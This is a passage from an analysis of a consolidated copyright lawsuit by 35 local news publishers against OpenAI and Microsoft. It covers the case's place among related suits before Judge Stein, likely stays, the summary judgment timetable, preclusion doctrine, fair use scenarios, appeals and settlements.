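OpenAI and Microsoft would face less of that pressure from the local papers, which have not identified a pirate library of news articles. The copyright owners in Bartz had also registered their books in time to qualify for statutory damages, whereas 30 of the local publishers are suing only over missing bylines and copyright notices.

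The settlement is also a poor precedent for removal, because Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded but did not have to delete or retrain its models.

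## The case's place among the other suits against OpenAI

The older cases before Judge Stein raise most of the questions that the local publishers' suit depends on. He will probably answer them before the local publishers have argued any.

### How the suits came before one judge

By early 2025, OpenAI was facing twelve copyright suits, eight in Manhattan and four in Northern California. It asked the panel of federal judges that can move related cases to one court to bring them all to California. Almost every plaintiff who responded wanted to keep the cases apart. In April 2025 the panel combined them in Manhattan, where Judge Stein was already handling six of the eight suits filed there.

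The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) explains that every case would need much the same evidence about how OpenAI trained its models. Lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath by then, and expected to question at least 40 more in the authors' class actions alone. The panel wanted to spare witnesses repeated questioning and prevent contradictory rulings.

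The plaintiffs argued that their cases were too different to combine. Novelists were suing over books, newspapers were suing over articles and chatbot answers, while Raw Story and The Intercept were suing only over missing bylines and copyright notices. The panel replied that the judge could put different kinds of claims on separate tracks.

Consolidation covers only the work before trial, including gathering evidence and ruling on summary judgment. Each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and claims and gets its own judgment. A suit that the panel moved from another district normally returns there for trial. The local publishers sued in Manhattan, so any trial of their suit would be there. The panel could also send Emmerich's suit to Judge Stein, but that suit would normally return to Mississippi for trial.

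The local publishers could save a lot of money by using evidence that other plaintiffs have already gathered. By April 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had handed over petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of training data. The publishers' lawyers would probably need the court's permission to see it, because much of the evidence in these cases is confidential.

The publishers also have little control over the arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Stein chose the lawyers who lead the plaintiffs' shared work. Platkin had not yet founded his firm. Peter Henderson of Princeton University told Bloomberg Law at the start that consolidation would make rulings more consistent but leave "fewer tries from different plaintiffs to find a winning set of arguments".

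### The news suits in order

| Plaintiffs | Sued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | December 2023 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Raw Story and AlterNet | February 2024 | Won their appeal on 4 December |
| The Intercept | February 2024 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Daily News group | April 2024 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | June 2024 | Awaiting summary judgment |
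| Ziff Davis | April 2025 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| California Newspapers group | November 2025 | Agreed to a pause |
| The 35 local publishers | June 2026 | No reported decision on a pause |
| Seattle Times and Newsday | September 2026 | No reported ruling |
| Emmerich and other small publishers | October 2026 | No reported ruling |

Papers from the same corporate family appear twice in this list. The Daily News group consists of eight papers owned by MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Dismiss Copyright Suit By Newspapers Against OpenAI, Microsoft*. The California Newspapers group adds nine more, including the Boston Herald and the San Diego Union-Tribune, according to Infrastructure Brief's *Nine U.S. papers sue OpenAI, Microsoft*. The first eight have spent two years gathering evidence. The other nine sued 19 months after the first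 eight and agreed to wait for the result.

The three-year time limit may help explain why so many publishers sued in 2026, before the third anniversary of the Times's suit. Filing protects a claim from that deadline even if the judge then puts the case on hold.

The older cases have also become more like the local publishers' case. The Times and the Daily News group have dropped a trademark claim and their main theory of contributory infringement, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in August, and the local publishers brought neither.

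### What has happened to the local publishers' suit

On 29 June, five days after the publishers sued, a federal judge asked them why their case should not wait for summary judgment in the older suits. Mealey's did not name the judge, but it was very probably Judge Stein, who had asked other latecomers the same question.

No outlet appears to have reported the publishers' reply, the judge's decision, any answer by OpenAI or Microsoft to the complaint, or any amended complaint. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a ChatGPT Is Eating the World chart dated 29 August, still included Richner v. Microsoft.

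A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, or 60 if it waives formal delivery. No response has been reported in five months, which may mean that the case was paused or that the parties agreed to an extension, though the legal press does not cover every filing.

Judge Stein's treatment of other late suits makes a pause likely. In December 2025 he asked U.S. News & World Report and the California Newspapers group to explain why their cases should go ahead (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein orders U.S. News and California Newspapers to show cause*, 2025). His *Order* (2025) gave the California group 11 days to respond and listed four cases that its suit might have to wait for: those of the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Both plaintiffs agreed to wait (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *U.S. News & World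 Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits*).

In April 2026, Judge Stein approved similar agreements in suits by Encyclopaedia Britannica and the entertainment data company Gracenote. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* reproduces the Britannica terms, which stop all deadlines until Stein decides the summary judgment motions in the active cases. Within 30 days of those rulings, the two sides must propose what to do next. Either side can ask him to restart the case sooner if it has a good reason.

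All four plaintiffs agreed to wait, so their cases don't show what Judge Stein would do if a publisher refused. The local publishers could argue against a pause on the grounds that ChatGPT is still fetching their pages and that some papers may not survive a long delay. But a pause would spare a three-person newsroom from producing documents and testimony on questions that the Times case may soon resolve. The main drawback is that the publishers could not make OpenAI search its training data for their articles during the pause.

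### The timetable in the older cases

OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news organisations awaiting a ruling all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The news organisations filed their opposition to the companies' motions on 23 October. That day, OpenAI filed its opposition to a separate motion by the book authors, largely under seal, according to PayAuthors.

Each side then gets a final reply. In March, Judge Stein moved the deadline for replies from 16 October to 6 November without setting a hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The news organisations filed their opposition two weeks later than that schedule allowed, so the replies have probably been delayed too.

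*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs on 6 November. The News/Media Alliance and America's Newspapers, two trade groups for publishers, filed in support of the news organisations. Local papers therefore have some representation in the argument, even if their own case is on hold.

As of 5 December, there appears to be no hearing date or ruling. A decision this year looks unlikely, given the amount of material and number of separate motions.

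### What a ruling for or against another publisher binds

A loss for the Times would not bind the local publishers. The Supreme Court held in Taylor v. Sturgell (2008) that a judgment generally binds only the parties to a case, with a few exceptions. The five registered publishers could argue against fair use again and bring their own evidence. But they would probably be arguing before the same judge, who would want to know how their case differed.

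If OpenAI loses to the Times, the local publishers may be able to hold it to the result. Under Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), a judge can stop a defendant from re-arguing an issue that it fully argued and lost against somebody else. This rule favours the publishers because a Times loss would not bind them.

The rule applies only if the issue is the same in both cases, the earlier court had to decide it, and the decision is final enough. Whether training a model serves a different purpose from journalism is nearly the same question for the Concord Monitor as for the Times, but whether ChatGPT has harmed the market for the Monitor's articles is a separate question. The Supreme Court also warned against rewarding plaintiffs who could easily have joined an earlier case but chose to wait for its outcome. The local publishers could reply that Judge Stein was putting late suits on hold instead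 of adding them to the active ones.

The most important ruling for the 30 publishers without infringement claims may be about OpenAI's intent. OpenAI argues that it was only cleaning text and hid nothing, and these arguments do not depend on fair use. These publishers could therefore lose their only claim even if Judge Stein rejected the fair use defence completely.

A ruling for OpenAI on intent would not formally bind the 30 newer plaintiffs. But OpenAI presumably ran the same software on all the newspapers' pages, so its reasons for using it would have been the same for the Rye Record as for the Daily News. To get a different ruling, the 30 would need evidence that the older plaintiffs' lawyers had not found in two years of looking.

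### What each fair use ruling would leave

The table shows what would remain of the local publishers' claims if Judge Stein applied the same reasoning to them. It does not account for the time limit or OpenAI's arguments about intent.

| Fair use ruling | Count I: infringement | Count II: responsibility for another company's infringement | Count III: removal of bylines and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
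| Training and retrieval both fair | Only answers that copy a reporter's wording, if the ruling leaves them open | Very little | Very little |
| Training fair, retrieval not | Fetched pages and answers based on them | Much weaker against Microsoft | Removal from fetched pages and answers |
| Retrieval fair, training not | Training collections and memorized articles | Most of the claim | Removal from training collections |
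| Neither fair | The whole claim | The whole claim | The whole claim |

After a complete win for OpenAI, the five registered publishers would probably want to keep their case on hold while the Times appealed.

A split ruling seems at least as likely as a complete win for either side, because OpenAI's argument is stronger for training than for retrieval. Judge Stein might also decide that training is fair use and leave a jury to decide the facts about ChatGPT's retrieval.

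This outcome would be worse for the local publishers than for the Times. The five registered publishers would need registrations covering the stories that ChatGPT or Copilot fetched, many of which are presumably recent. Their evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI is mostly about the supercomputer used for training, so it would be much less useful in a case about retrieval. The other 30 would lose the best-supported part of their claim, which concerns the tools OpenAI used to prepare training text.

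If Judge Stein rejected fair use for training, all 35 publishers would be in a stronger position, but their case would only move to the stage the Times had reached in 2024, when it began searching OpenAI's data. OpenAI could still dispute whether particular registered articles were in that data and whether the publishers had sued in time.

### Appeals

Whoever loses on fair use will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Its rulings on the law would govern the local publishers' case as well, because they bind trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but they would not bind a judge in Mississippi.

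A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished with the whole case. In Kadrey v. Meta, nobody had brought an early appeal of the fair use ruling by July 2026, a year after it was issued, and a trial on other issues was still ahead, according to slides by law professor Contreras (2026). If OpenAI won completely against one news organisation, that organisation could appeal straight away, because each suit in the group has its own judgment. After a mixed ruling, an early appeal on a legal question would usually need permission from both Judge Stein and the appeals court.

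That is how the fair use question in Thomson Reuters v. Ross reached an appeals court before trial. The appeals court ruled in September 2026, 19 months after the trial judge did. If Judge Stein ruled in early 2027 and an appeal took as long, the appeals court would rule in the second half of 2028. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The Britannica pause ends when the court rules on summary judgment, even if a party appeals. If the local publishers' case is on hold under similar terms, they would have 30 days after those rulings to propose a next step jointly with OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies would have good reason to ask for a longer pause if they lost, and the publishers might also want one if the Times lost.

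### Settlements

A settlement between the Times and OpenAI would not bind the local publishers or pay them anything. Judge Stein would still have to decide the other four news organisations' motions, but those plaintiffs would have to continue without the Times's money and lawyers.

If all five settled, the local publishers might not get the ruling they had been waiting for. The book authors' cases might still produce a ruling on training, but it would be less useful on news retrieval. A later news suit would then have to take the lead, perhaps the one by the California Newspapers group, which sued seven months before the local publishers.

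The local publishers can also settle on their own at any time, including during a pause. The 30 with only the removal claim probably have the most to gain from settling before Judge Stein rules on OpenAI's intent. Until he rules, OpenAI faces the risk of a large award. If he finds no evidence of unlawful intent, OpenAI would have little reason to offer them anything.
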